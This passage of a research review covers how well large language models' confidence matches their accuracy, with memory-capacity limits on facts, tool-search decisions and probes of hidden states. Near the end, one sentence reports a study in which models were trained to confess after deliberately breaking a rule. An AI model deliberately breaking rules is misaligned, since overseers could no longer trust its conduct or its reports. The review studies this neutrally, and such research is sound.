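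However, the model writes one token at a time, so it must start adjusting at the first token, before the answer appears. If a given opening word leads to the majority answer with probability $g$, the model has to multiply that word's probability by $1 - g/2$ before rescaling. It must therefore be able to estimate $g$ from the question and the first few words of its reply. It doesn't need to estimate whether the majority answer is correct.

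Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated over groups exactly when no adjustment of this type would lower its loss. They also prove that a model needs little extra computation to make the adjustment if it can estimate which group its reply will fall into. They still assume informally, as in the original argument, that pretraining finds every such easy improvement.

The theory predicts that a base model, one that has had only pretraining, will be calibrated when it answers directly. It doesn't predict this for models trained further with other objectives, such as reinforcement learning. It also predicts calibration problems when a model reasons step by step, because the model often can't predict its final answer before reasoning.

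More than 650 tests, covering models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and two sets each of mathematical and factual questions, gave largely consistent results. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a phrase or a sentence, including models with less than a billion parameters, and the more accurate ones were no better calibrated than the rest. Many post-trained models were overconfident. Base models that reasoned through school mathematics problems were underconfident. Their most common final answer was almost always right, but it made up well under 100% of their answers.

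Nakkiran and colleagues also trained a small add-on to predict a model's distribution of answers from the question alone, which doesn't require knowing the correct answers. Across 15 combinations of model size and answer style, the models whose answers were easier to predict were better calibrated. The poor results came from the five combinations with step-by-step reasoning and from the smallest model answering in sentences, so this is better evidence for a difference between two groups than for a smooth relationship.

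The argument also requires the test questions to resemble the training data. Nakkiran and colleagues would not expect calibration on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, about which much of what people write is false.

### Agreement and stated confidence in commercial chatbots

The models that most people use have been through post-training, and their agreement is much less well calibrated. Wang and colleagues sampled up to 50 replies per question from five commercial models, had GPT-5.4 group them by meaning, and graded them against reference answers. They also asked each model to state its confidence. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) of both measures on SimpleQA and on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE):

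| Model | SimpleQA: correct | Stated | Agreement | HLE: correct | Stated | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 33.6% | 0.52 | 0.18 | 10.1% | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.2% | 0.20 | 0.35 | 20.5% | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.9% | 0.38 | 0.17 | 15.1% | 0.79 | 0.52 |
| Grok 4.20 | 22.9% | 0.61 | 0.35 | 6.9% | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| Mistral Large | 26.0% | 0.60 | 0.51 | 5.3% | 0.81 | 0.67 |

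Adding a third set, PopQA, made 15 pairs of model and benchmark, and agreement had the lower error in 12 of them. But even its lowest error was 0.17. The models often repeated the same wrong answer. Claude Opus 4.6 was right on 48.2% of the SimpleQA questions, while its average agreement was about 0.84.

Part of the error comes from sampling. If a model is evenly split between two answers, the more frequent answer in ten replies has an average share of 0.62 rather than 0.5, because the evaluator chooses that answer after seeing the counts. With 50 replies, the average is still 0.56. Wang and colleagues avoid this by choosing the answer from one half of the replies and measuring its share in the other half. The agreement figures above come from this method.

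Splitting the replies lowered the ECE in all 15 cases, by between 0.006 and 0.020, but a lower ECE isn't necessarily more accurate. Choosing the answer from only half the replies sometimes selects the model's second most likely answer. This lowers the measured confidence, which tends to reduce the ECE of an overconfident model. Wang and colleagues show that for some questions with a moderate gap between the top two answers, splitting gives a result farther from what unlimited sampling would give. These corrections are small compared with the errors in the table, so they don't change the conclusion that the models were overconfident.

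### A benchmark on scientific questions

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Calibration in Large Language Model Long-Form Question Answering* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) uses a much larger set of long replies, 685,000 in total. The researchers took 250 questions from each of seven question sets, mostly on science and arithmetic, and sampled ten replies per prompt from up to 20 open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. To imitate open-ended answering with multiple-choice questions, they had the model reason about each option separately and judge it correct or incorrect.

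They compared four measures:

- Agreement among the sampled replies rose and fell with accuracy and gave the most reliable calibration.
- Stated confidence took only a few values, most of them high. It had no meaningful relation to accuracy in models without special training in reasoning. OpenAI's open reasoning models did somewhat better on the harder sets.
- The probability of "True", when the model judged its own answer, was close to 1 for several models whether or not the answer was right.
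- The last measure estimated for each token whether the likely alternatives would change the meaning, then multiplied the results. It fell towards zero as replies grew longer. A reply of 200 tokens with 0.99 each would score 0.13.

This is good evidence that agreement between replies helps predict correctness in long reasoning. It is weaker evidence about free text, because every reply ended in a number or a verdict on a given option, so it was easy to tell which replies matched. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that grouping replies reliably is still a problem for open-ended questions, and that sampling many replies takes a lot of compute.

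### What one calibration error leaves out

Müller and colleagues also found that ECE could rank confidence measures in the wrong order. In one of two calibration plots they show, higher scores clearly went with higher accuracy. In the other, the scores had no meaningful relation to accuracy, yet the ECE was lower and even the AUROC was only slightly worse.

This happens when nearly all the confidence figures are similar, because ECE then mostly measures overall accuracy. A model that is certain of every answer has an ECE of 0.05 if it is right 95% of the time and 0.95 if it is right 5% of the time, although its confidence is equally uninformative in both cases. In general, a model's average overconfidence can't exceed its error rate. A ranking of models by ECE is therefore partly a ranking by accuracy, and an easy benchmark can hide a problem that a harder one would expose. Müller and colleagues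 recommend using ECE only alongside the calibration plot and other summary measures.

The mix of questions matters for the same reason. GPT-5.4's agreement had an ECE of 0.18 on SimpleQA and 0.45 on Humanity's Last Exam. On a test with equal numbers of questions from each, it would be at most 0.32, so no single figure is GPT-5.4's calibration error. Missing questions can also distort a comparison between models. Wang and colleagues' PopQA results for Claude come from 499 questions, while those for the other four models come from about 1,900 to 2,000 each.

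Bins add another source of error when confidence comes from counting replies. With 50 replies and ten bins, a share of 0.70 lies on the edge between two bins, so one different reply can move the question into the other bin. Wang and colleagues' general bound on this error shrinks only with the fourth root of the number of replies, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many replies.

Grading errors also distort measured calibration. Suppose a calibrated model gives 100 answers with 0.8 confidence, and 80 are correct. A grader that rejects a tenth of the correct answers and accepts a tenth of the wrong ones will mark 74 as correct, so the model appears overconfident by 0.06. The effect is much larger when a grading rule doesn't suit the type of answer. A common automatic rule counts an answer as correct if its word overlap with the reference, on a scale from 0 to 1, is above 0.5. "The capital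 of Australia is Canberra" scores only about 0.3 against the reference "Canberra", so the rule marks it wrong.

Aichberger and colleagues used this overlap rule only for short answers and added a language model as a second grader. Even for short answers, the results depended on the grader. For one version of Llama 3.1 8B, semantic entropy from group shares had an AUROC of 0.80 with the overlap rule and 0.72 with the language model. For full-sentence answers, which only the language model graded, the AUROC was 0.60. AUROC measures discrimination, but ECE depends on the same grades.

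### Long answers

A biography might contain 20 claims, each with a 95% chance of being true. If the errors are independent, the whole biography has a 36% chance of being correct. But if the errors all come from confusing two people with the same name, that chance could be as high as 95%. So perfectly calibrated confidence in each claim doesn't determine how confident to be in the whole reply.

One solution is to test each claim separately. Farquhar and colleagues split a paragraph into factual claims and wrote questions that those claims would answer. A model's repeated answers to each question can then be grouped as before. This works for claims that someone can check, but the result depends on which claims are counted. If a reply makes ten difficult claims with 0.9 confidence and six are true, the ECE is 0.3. Adding 20 trivial claims, all true and stated with certainty, lowers it to 0.1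 without making the difficult claims more reliable.

Another solution is to start from what the reader wants to know. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) judges a long text by the forecasts people make after reading it. A reader gives probabilities for the possible answers to a related question, and the evaluator checks whether those probabilities are calibrated. If the text says "probably 1912, though some sources give 1913", the reader should divide her probability between the two years. Trivial claims don't improve the score unless they bear on her question.

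Training a model this way with human readers would be very expensive, so Band and colleagues trained theirs with simulated readers and then tested it on people. People who read its texts made better-calibrated forecasts than those who read texts from strong baselines trained for factual accuracy, and their forecasts had comparable or better accuracy. The improvement carried over to scientific questions. Individual claims were also calibrated in a simulated evaluation on biographies, which the training hadn't included.

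This defines calibration clearly for long answers, but it makes calibration depend on the readers and the questions as well as the text. A reader who already knows the subject may make good forecasts after reading a misleading text. A reader with an unusual question may get no help from a text that scored well on the standard questions.

### Questions with many right answers

Agreement among a model's replies understates its confidence when a question has several right answers. In an extreme case, a model that answered "Name a city" by spreading its replies evenly over 100 cities would have an agreement of 0.01 and an accuracy of 100%.

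If the request is for a random city, correctness isn't enough, because a model that always says "Paris" has not chosen at random. Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, use "calibration" in a different sense, to mean a match between the model's output probabilities and the distribution the request intends. For a random number from 1 to 10, each number should usually have a probability of 0.1. This differs from calibration of generated text, where the target is the source of the training data. Ordinary text mentions Paris far more often than most cities, so a model that reproduced its source would pick Paris too often when asked for a random city.

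They fine-tuned 12 open models on requests for random numbers from 24 families of probability distributions, then tested them on 12 other families. The typical distance between the models' samples and the target distribution fell by a factor of two to four. The training also changed replies to 102 requests for random items such as names, cities and foods. With the better of the two training methods for these requests, the share of distinct replies among 100 rose from 11% to 49% for Qwen3-14B and from 6% to 40% for Gemma-3-27B, but fell from 36% to 19% for Llama-3.2-3B.

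More varied answers don't necessarily match the intended distribution better, however. A fair choice among the 118 chemical elements would give about 68 different answers in 100 tries, which provides a target for comparison. For a random city, the intended distribution could give every city the same chance or weight cities by population, and Baldelli and colleagues measured only variety on these requests. The training also reduced performance, mainly in arithmetic. GPT-OSS-20B gave more varied replies, but its score on a test that rewards replies that are both new and useful fell from 3.8 to 2.2.

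### Contested questions

Graders disagree about whether some answers are correct. Suppose a model answers 100 questions about the causes of historical events, each with a confidence of 0.7. One historian accepts 80 of the answers and another accepts 55. The model is underconfident by 0.1 according to the first historian's grades and overconfident by 0.15 according to the second's. Asking more questions would make both figures more precise but would not bring them closer together.

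An evaluator could instead ask what share of historians would accept each answer. That share can be checked, so a model could be calibrated about it. But a model could predict historians' opinions perfectly even if most historians were wrong about the event. For questions of value, such as whether a punishment was fair, people also disagree about whether there is a fact against which to measure the model's confidence.

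### Where the definition holds

Calibration of confidence is well defined when evaluators can fix the grouping rule, the grading rule and the set of questions before they see any replies, and when competent graders would agree. Short factual questions, mathematics problems with one final answer and forecasts of events with a clear outcome usually meet these conditions. So do checkable claims in a long reply, if they are chosen by a fixed rule. For requests with many right answers, confidence in correctness is well defined, but whether the model's replies match an intended distribution is defined only if the request makes that distribution clear.

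Better evidence could extend the list. Two teams could independently split the same long replies into claims and grade them. If the calibration errors they measured differed by no more than chance would explain, the choice of claims would matter less than it now appears to. Having readers ask their own questions about a text would show whether the calibration of forecasts depends on the evaluator's choice of questions. For random choices, researchers could ask people what distribution they had in mind and use their answers as the target. For contested questions, graders would have to agree on what counts as a correct answer, and a larger sample of replies can't produce that agreement.

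## What limited memory does to a model's confidence

Even if calibration is well defined for short factual questions, it may be the wrong goal for a model that can't store all the answers. Kalai and Vempala's theorem is about facts that are missing from the training data. A model can also make mistakes about facts it saw in training, because its parameters hold too few bits to distinguish them from similar falsehoods.

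### Bloom filters

Programmers have long used a kind of memory that saves space by allowing a few errors. In 1970 Burton Howard Bloom considered a program that hyphenates English words. Simple rules work for 90% of a 500,000-word dictionary, but the program has to look up the other 50,000 on a disk, which is slow. A small, fast memory that showed which words were exceptions would let the program skip the disk for most of the others.

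A Bloom filter stores words using a row of bits that all start at 0. Several fixed functions each turn a word into a position in the row. To store a word, the program sets the bits at that word's positions to 1. To check whether it stored a word, the program looks at the bits at that word's positions. If any of them is still 0, it never stored the word.

Suppose one exception has positions 2, 7 and 11, and another has 4, 7 and 14. An ordinary word with positions 2, 4 and 11 then passes the check, although the program never stored it. Stored words always pass, and with about 10 bits per stored word, about 1% of other words do too. Even the best possible filter of this kind needs $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ bits per stored word to let through only a share $\varepsilon$ of other words, or 6.6 bits for 1%.

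In Bloom's program, such an error causes one unnecessary disk read, but a chatbot that relied on the same check to answer a question would give a false answer.

### The memory needed per fact

Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, treat a language model as a memory of this type. They imagine a vast set of plausible claims, of which $n$ are facts. The facts are a random selection, like the phone numbers in use, so nothing about a claim shows whether it is true. The trained model gives any claim a score from 0 to 1 for the chance that it is a fact. Its memory budget is the number of bits of information its parameters hold about the set of facts. Every claim outside that set counts as false, so the model's errors can't come from facts missing from its training data.

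Let $\mu_K$ be the distribution of the model's scores on facts and $\mu_N$ the distribution of its scores on falsehoods. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much they differ:

$$\text{KL}(\mu_K \,\|\, \mu_N) = \sum_x \mu_K(x)\,\log_2 \frac{\mu_K(x)}{\mu_N(x)}$$

The KL divergence between the distributions of scores for facts and for falsehoods is zero if they are the same, and large if facts often get scores that falsehoods rarely get. Guo and Li prove that when there are many facts but far more falsehoods, the number of bits of memory needed per fact equals the smallest KL divergence that keeps the errors within given limits. No model can stay within those limits with fewer bits, but some can get arbitrarily close to this minimum.

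A simple case shows where the formula comes from. Suppose we fill a memory with random contents, and each claim has a chance $q$ of getting a high score. The chance that all $n$ facts get a high score is $q^n$, so we would have to try about $1/q^n$ contents to find one that gives them all high scores. Specifying which one takes $n\log_2(1/q)$ bits, or $\log_2(1/q)$ per fact. In this memory, all facts and a share $q$ of falsehoods have the high score, so the sum above has a single term, which is also $\log_2(1/q)$.

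### Why some falsehoods score as high as facts

Guo and Li then ask which scores are best under the logarithmic score. The optimum is unique. All facts get the same high score, a share $q$ of the falsehoods get that score too, and the rest of the falsehoods get 0. With $b$ bits per fact,

$$q = 2^{-b}$$

In the best model, any falsehood with a positive score shares that score with some facts. If only falsehoods had a given positive score, lowering them all to 0 would reduce the loss without taking extra memory. The best model also uses the same number of bits for every fact, because each further bit for a fact reduces the loss by less than the one before. It therefore doesn't give doubtful claims a range of middling scores.

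With 3 bits of memory per fact, a model cannot distinguish one in eight falsehoods from facts. No confidence threshold can reject these falsehoods without also rejecting every fact. Doubling the memory to 6 bits per fact would reduce the share to one in 64.

Forgetting some facts can be worse than recognising them all less reliably. With the same 3 bits per fact on average, a memory could forget half of the facts and confuse only one falsehood in 255 with the other half. But the forgotten facts would then be mixed in with nearly all the falsehoods, so the model couldn't safely give any of these claims a score near 0. If half of the claims people ask about are true, the best average logarithmic loss is 0.49 for this memory and 0.20 for the one that recognises every fact.

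### Calibration depends on the mix of questions

Guo and Li don't calculate the calibrated value of the high score, but it follows from Bayes' rule. If a share $\pi$ of the claims that users ask about are true, it is

$$\frac{\pi}{\pi + (1-\pi)\,q}$$

Suppose the model has 3 bits of memory per fact and users ask about 800 claims. If half are true, all 400 facts and 50 of the 400 falsehoods get the high score, so the calibrated score is 400/450, or about 0.89. If only 1% are true, all 8 facts and 99 of the 792 falsehoods get the high score, so the calibrated score is 8/107, or about 0.07.

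A model that learned to give a score of 0.89 on the first set of claims would be badly overconfident on the second, where 8 facts and 99 falsehoods would get that score. Its ECE there would be only 0.11, because it would correctly give the other 693 claims a score of 0. Recalibration would lower the 0.89 to 0.07, but those facts and falsehoods would still share a score. The AUROC is 0.94 on both sets, before and after recalibration.

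A high score multiplies the odds that a claim is true by $2^b$, which is 8 in this example. The starting odds depend on who is asking, but this factor depends only on the memory, so a developer who knows that a new group of users will mostly paste in rumours can lower the starting odds without grading a new set of answers. But a chatbot that serves both these users and students checking their notes can't be calibrated for each group with one score, unless something in the question shows which group it comes from.

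Open questions mix more wrong answers in with the right one. If a model looked for someone's birthday by checking every date against a memory with 3 bits per fact, about 45 of the 364 wrong dates would score as high as the right one. Its confidence in each of these dates, including the right one, should then be about 2%. Storing the birthday exactly takes $\log_2 365$, or about 8.5 bits.

### Tests on random strings and book numbers

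Guo and Li first trained small transformers, the type of network most language models use, to recognise 15,145 random strings of 15 letters. The networks had between 8,767 and 33,085 parameters. Each training step used all 15,145 strings, labelled as facts, and an equal number of new random strings, labelled as false. Some false strings still scored as high as the facts. The KL divergence between the two sets of scores was about 12% above the theorem's minimum for the losses the networks reached.

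When training penalised errors on facts more heavily, the networks recognised facts more reliably but gave high scores to many more falsehoods. They also stored less information per fact, so Guo and Li advise developers to emphasise rejecting falsehoods. When training penalised errors on facts only lightly, the scores spread out instead of gathering at the single high value the theory predicts.

The second experiment used Qwen3.5-2B, an open pretrained model with two billion parameters. Guo and Li kept its weights fixed and trained a small add-on (a LoRA adapter) to recognise 10,000 numbers, either random 13-digit numbers or real ISBNs, which identify books. The fake ISBNs had real prefixes and valid check digits. Over twelve runs, the KL divergence was 14% to 22% above the minimum, with no clear difference between the two kinds of number. Pretraining made the model learn faster but did not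 noticeably help it tell real ISBNs from fake ones. In one of the ISBN runs, the scores carried about 3.4 bits per fact, close to the example above.

These are good tests of whether ordinary training approaches the theoretical optimum, although Guo and Li used only one random seed. They are weaker evidence about chatbots, because the tasks closely match the theorem's assumptions. Real facts often follow patterns, which should make errors rarer than the theorem predicts. For example, a person's name gives some information about where they were born. Other differences could make errors more common. Guo and Li's models trained on labelled falsehoods, while pretraining mostly uses text without such labels. The theorem also assumes that all facts are equally important and that the model scores claims written by someone else, whereas a chatbot has to write its own answer.

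### How many bits a model can store

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much factual knowledge models can store by training them from scratch on invented biographies. They used each model's accuracy to calculate the minimum number of bits it must have stored. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter if each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit if it appeared 100 times. Rounding the parameters to 8 bits each after training did not reduce this capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

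At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters can store 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and all English textbooks. The birth date, birthplace, university, degree subject and employer in one of their biographies take about 47 bits, so the whole model could store about 300 million such biographies, far fewer than one for each of the world's roughly eight billion people.

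In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random sequences, which contain no patterns to learn. They counted how many fewer bits each sequence took to write down with the model's help. As they added sequences, the total reduction rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter with 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83. This method measures how well a model can compress its training data, while Allen-Zhu and Li measured facts that a model can use to answer questions.

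*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines these results into a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter. It also cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a large public database, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data.

Other experiments have given results outside this range. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed the method of Morris and colleagues but had its models memorise random labels, and found about 0.8 bits per parameter. Guo and Li's adapters stored only 0.17 to 0.27 bits per trainable parameter, whereas *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured up to 2.00 with a different task and base model. Multiplying a model's parameter count by a standard figure therefore gives only a rough estimate of how much it can store.

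It is even less clear how much of this capacity goes to obscure facts. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed one part useful text with seven parts junk, the capacity for useful facts that appeared 100 times fell by a factor of 20. Putting a special marker before the useful text, similar to adding a website's name, reduced the drop to a factor of 2. Guo and Li argue that models usually use their limited capacity for grammar and reasoning rather than random facts, because learning grammar and reasoning lowers the training loss more. They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which a model with about 253 million parameters was only about 40% accurate on facts about invented people who appeared four times in training. A model with 7.2 million parameters wrote grammatical sentences but got almost all of these facts wrong.

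If 1% of the 14 billion bits goes to 50 million obscure facts, each fact has 2.8 bits, and about one falsehood in seven looks like a fact. If a model twice as large used the same share of its capacity for the same facts, the figure would be about one in 48. Larger models should therefore make far fewer errors of this kind on any fixed set of facts, although people can always ask about more obscure ones.

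### Choosing which errors to make

Since calibration can't separate the facts from the falsehoods that look like them, a developer might aim for the best trade-off between two errors, forgetting facts and accepting falsehoods. For a model that simply accepts or rejects each claim, Guo and Li's theorem gives this trade-off exactly. If the model forgets a share $f$ of the facts and accepts a share $e$ of the falsehoods, it needs at least

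$$b = (1-f)\log_2\frac{1-f}{e} + f\log_2\frac{f}{1-e}$$

bits per fact. The table shows four ways to use 3 bits. The last three columns give the total value of the model's decisions on 100 claims, half of them true, if accepting a fact earns 1 and accepting a falsehood loses $L$.

| Facts forgotten | Falsehoods accepted | Value, $L=1$ | Value, $L=3$ | Value, $L=9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12.5% | 43.8 | 31.3 | −6.3 |
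| 10% | 7.0% | 41.5 | 34.5 | 13.6 |
| 30% | 2.2% | 33.9 | 31.8 | 25.3 |
| 50% | 0.4% | 24.8 | 24.4 | 23.2 |

When the penalty for errors is low, the model should store every fact and accept some falsehoods, but when the penalty is high, it should leave out some facts to accept fewer falsehoods. It still can't avoid falsehoods entirely, because with an unlimited set of possible claims, that would require either unlimited memory or rejecting every claim.

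The developer has to choose the trade-off between forgetting facts and accepting falsehoods before the model stores the facts. A model trained to the optimum for the logarithmic score gives every claim it accepts the same confidence, so its risk-coverage curve is flat over those claims. If it rejected half of them at random, it would forget 50% of the facts and still accept 6.25% of the falsehoods. A memory built to forget half of the facts would accept only 0.4% of the falsehoods. This is a serious objection to training for accurate probabilities first and adding caution later, at least for facts without patterns.

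The trade-off curve doesn't depend on the share of claims people ask about that are true, so it is a fairer way to compare two models' memories than ECE. The best point on the curve, however, changes with that share. If only 1% of the claims were true, a model with 3 bits per fact that remembered every fact would accept about 12 falsehoods for each fact, and even with $L=1$ it would do better to forget some facts.

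### Choosing what to store

A developer can also give some facts more bits than others. Suppose a model stores equal numbers of drug doses and old football scores, with 3 bits per fact on average. If false claims about doses do 16 times as much harm, counting both how often people ask and how bad each error is, the total harm is proportional to

$$16 \times 2^{-b_1} + 2^{-b_2}, \qquad b_1 + b_2 = 6$$

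where $b_1$ and $b_2$ are the bits per dose and per score. The total is 2.125 with 3 bits each. It is lowest, at 1, with 5 bits for each dose and 1 for each score. The model would then accept one false dose in 32 but half of all false football scores. A developer who only wanted each score to be calibrated would have no reason to prefer this allocation.

Ordinary training allocates memory mainly by repetition. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, models stored about twice as many bits per parameter for facts that appeared 1,000 times as for facts that appeared 100 times. How often a fact appears online may roughly reflect how often people ask about it, but it is a poor guide to the harm an error would do. The right dose of a rare drug may appear on only a few pages, while the score of a famous game appears on thousands. Guo and Li's analysis supports extra training on important random facts,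 which tends to increase the share of memory used for them.

### Retrieval and deciding when to search

A model that can search a database or the web doesn't have to store every fact, and Guo and Li note that its memory is no longer the limit. The model could use its scores to decide what to look up, as Bloom's program uses the filter. If 8 of 800 claims are true, it would look up the 107 claims with the high score and reject the rest. With a reliable source, the confusion in its memory would lead to 99 unnecessary searches instead of 99 false statements.

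Yona and colleagues argue that tools solve the problem of limited storage but create a new problem of control. The model has to decide when it can answer without a tool, and which information to use when tool results conflict with its own knowledge or with each other.

To see how this judgment depends on confidence, suppose a correct answer earns 1, an error loses $L$, a search costs $s$, and answers after a search are correct with probability $a$. An answer from memory with calibrated confidence $c$ earns $(1+L)c - L$ on average, while searching first earns $(1+L)a - L - s$. Searching is therefore better when

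$$c < a - \frac{s}{1+L}$$

With $a = 0.95$, $L = 3$ and $s = 0.4$, the model should search if its confidence is below 0.85. When half of the claims are true, a model with a confidence of 0.89 should skip the search. If only 1% are true and its confidence is still 0.89, it will also skip the search, even though these claims are nearly always false. So a model that can search still needs confidence that suits the mix of questions.

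Current evidence suggests small models are poor at deciding when to search. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, gave four open models the 817 questions in TruthfulQA. They counted a model as needing to search on a question if it got at least one of ten attempts wrong without tools. Then they gave each model a search tool and recorded which questions it searched on. In the table, a mismatch is an unneeded search or a failure to search when needed.

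| Model | Searched when needed | Searched when not needed | Mismatch | Mismatch if it never searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 32% | 18% | 31% | 26% |
| Qwen3-4B | 40% | 34% | 42% | 31% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43% | 21% | 31% | 28% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 26% | 17% | 33% | 27% |

All four models searched on fewer than half of the questions where they needed to. On this measure, each would have scored better by never searching. But the measure penalizes an unnecessary search as much as a missed one, although an unnecessary search usually does less harm. The definition of need is also strict, since a model that is right 95% of the time on a question has a 40% chance of at least one error in ten attempts. Cheng and colleagues could partly predict the need to search from the models' hidden states, and conclude that most mismatches between need and search arise because models fail to act on this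 information.

Searching can also make models answer questions that have no answer. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable, such as who won the 2030 World Cup. Searching Wikipedia raised average accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%. On the unanswerable ones, eight of the nine models abstained less often when they could search. The average drop was about 6 percentage points, but one small model, Hermes3-3B, fell by 33 points, and the average drop for the other eight was a modest 2.5. Most of the nine models date from 2024 or 2025.

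Xie and colleagues found that most of the gain in accuracy for OpenAI's o4-mini came from the first search. Its accuracy stopped improving after about seven searches, but it kept getting worse at abstaining on unanswerable questions as they allowed more searches. Models abstained more often when the search results contained evidence that a question had no answer.

Benchmarks that grade only the final answer can miss these failures, because a good search engine can make up for a model that cannot detect when it needs to search. Yona and colleagues therefore recommend that tests of models with tools also penalise searching for facts the model has already learned and trusting sources that contradict them, even when the final answer is correct. The second penalty needs care, because a model with little memory per fact may be confident in a falsehood that the source corrects.

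## Whether training can teach a model which of its answers are wrong

If training can teach a model to tell its errors from its correct answers, calibrated confidence will be high for most correct answers and low for most errors. Otherwise, calibrated confidence will stay close to the model's average accuracy, and users will learn little from it.

### Training models to predict their own accuracy

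In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open models to predict how well they would do on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic. Each model gave its confidence before answering and without step-by-step reasoning. The confidence came from a small add-on and a linear probe, which turned the model's final hidden state into a number from 0 to 1.

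Accuracy on a question here means the probability that the model gives to the correct option. Yax and colleagues also measured output consistency, which is

$$1 - \frac{H}{\ln M}$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the model's probabilities for the $M$ options. Suppose a model gives one option a probability of 0.97 and three others 0.01 each. Its consistency is 0.88 whichever option is right. Its accuracy is 0.97 if its favourite is right and 0.01 if another option is. Consistency therefore can't separate a confident error from a confident correct answer.

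Before training, the confidence that models stated in words had a correlation of only 0.04 with accuracy. After training, the probe's confidence had a correlation of 0.73 with accuracy, even on question categories left out of training. But this confidence tracked different things on different subjects. When Qwen3.5-9B trained on medical questions, its confidence on new medical topics correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81), and was far too high on many questions where the model reliably chose a wrong option.

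The prediction also never fell below 25%, the accuracy of a random guess among four options. Accuracy can fall below that level only if the model favours a wrong option, so a prediction below 25% would have been a sign that the model recognised a confident error.

Arithmetic gave the opposite result. The correlation was 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency, probably because the arithmetic test was much closer to the training data. The test consisted of easy multiplications, and the training had included easy additions and harder multiplications. The medical test covered topics separate from those in its training data, such as ophthalmology.

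Yax and colleagues tested this explanation by subtracting confidence's correlation with consistency from its correlation with accuracy, so a positive result means that confidence followed accuracy more closely. For models trained on arithmetic, the difference was 0.23 on arithmetic tests and −0.14 on science and medicine. They also measured how far each test question was from the most similar training questions. As this distance grew, confidence shifted from following accuracy towards following consistency, with a correlation of 0.49.

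The order in which the models learned also fits. In science and medicine, their confidence at first tracked how consistent their answers were, on both training and test questions. With more training, it tracked accuracy almost perfectly on the training questions but still tracked consistency on the test questions. The models had apparently memorised which training questions they got wrong.

The final hidden state determines the probabilities of the options, so the probe might have been reading consistency off the model's output. To check this, Yax and colleagues repeated the training with a probe halfway through the network. Confidence still followed consistency on science and medicine, but its advantage in following accuracy on arithmetic almost disappeared.

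A model needs less information to memorise which of its answers are wrong than to memorise the correct answers. If it gets a quarter of its questions wrong, memorising which ones takes about 0.8 bits per question, while memorising a birthday takes 8.5 bits. However, memorising these errors doesn't help with a question that nobody graded during training.

Despite these results, trained confidence can still be more informative than an average. A model that is more consistent on questions it gets right can use consistency to sort its answers, and a correlation of 0.81 with accuracy is useful. But errors that the model makes consistently will still be among the answers that look safest. The experiment tested only small models that answered multiple-choice questions without reasoning, so larger models that write free text might learn something more general.

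### Whether hidden states contain a signal of truth

A model's hidden states might distinguish true answers from false ones even when its output doesn't. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Inside-Out* with about 1,700 questions that each asked for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label or a book's author. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question from three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and added the correct answer if it was missing. They then used about 2,000 other questions to train a linear probe to predict from the hidden states whether an answer was correct.

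The probe's score was how often it ranked a correct answer above a wrong answer to the same question. It did better than every measure computed from the models' output probabilities, by an average of 40% in relative terms. The advantage was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced the correct answer in 1,000 attempts.

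This is good evidence that the models encode some knowledge that their answers don't reflect. It is weaker evidence that they can detect their own errors, because the probe compared answers to the same question. To decide whether to trust a single answer, a user needs scores that are comparable across questions. Suppose a probe scores the right author of one book at 0.3 and a wrong candidate at 0.2, but scores a wrong author of another book at 0.9. The probe ranks the two candidates for the first book correctly, but any threshold low enough to accept the right author also accepts the wrong author of the second book.

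Picking the sampled answer that the probe scored highest improved accuracy by 12% in relative terms over the model's standard answer. A further 40% gain was not possible because the models almost never produced the correct answers that the probe would have scored highest. A developer could use such a probe to choose among answers even if the probe couldn't show when all of them are wrong.

Probes tend to do much worse on unfamiliar material. Yona and colleagues cite four studies in which probes for truth generalised poorly. They also cite Joglekar and colleagues, who trained models to confess when they had deliberately broken a rule. The training didn't make the models confess factual errors, perhaps because they had no internal sign of them. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained an entire 7-billion-parameter model to judge another model's answers. It reached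 an AUROC of 0.78 on mathematics, the subject of its training, but averaged only 0.55 on five other sets of questions, barely better than chance.

*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) lists better results for two methods that detect errors from hidden states, with AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.90. The second figure is for TruthfulQA, the set of questions about common misconceptions. A detector can do well on one set of questions and still transfer poorly to others, because it can learn which kinds of question in that set lead to errors.

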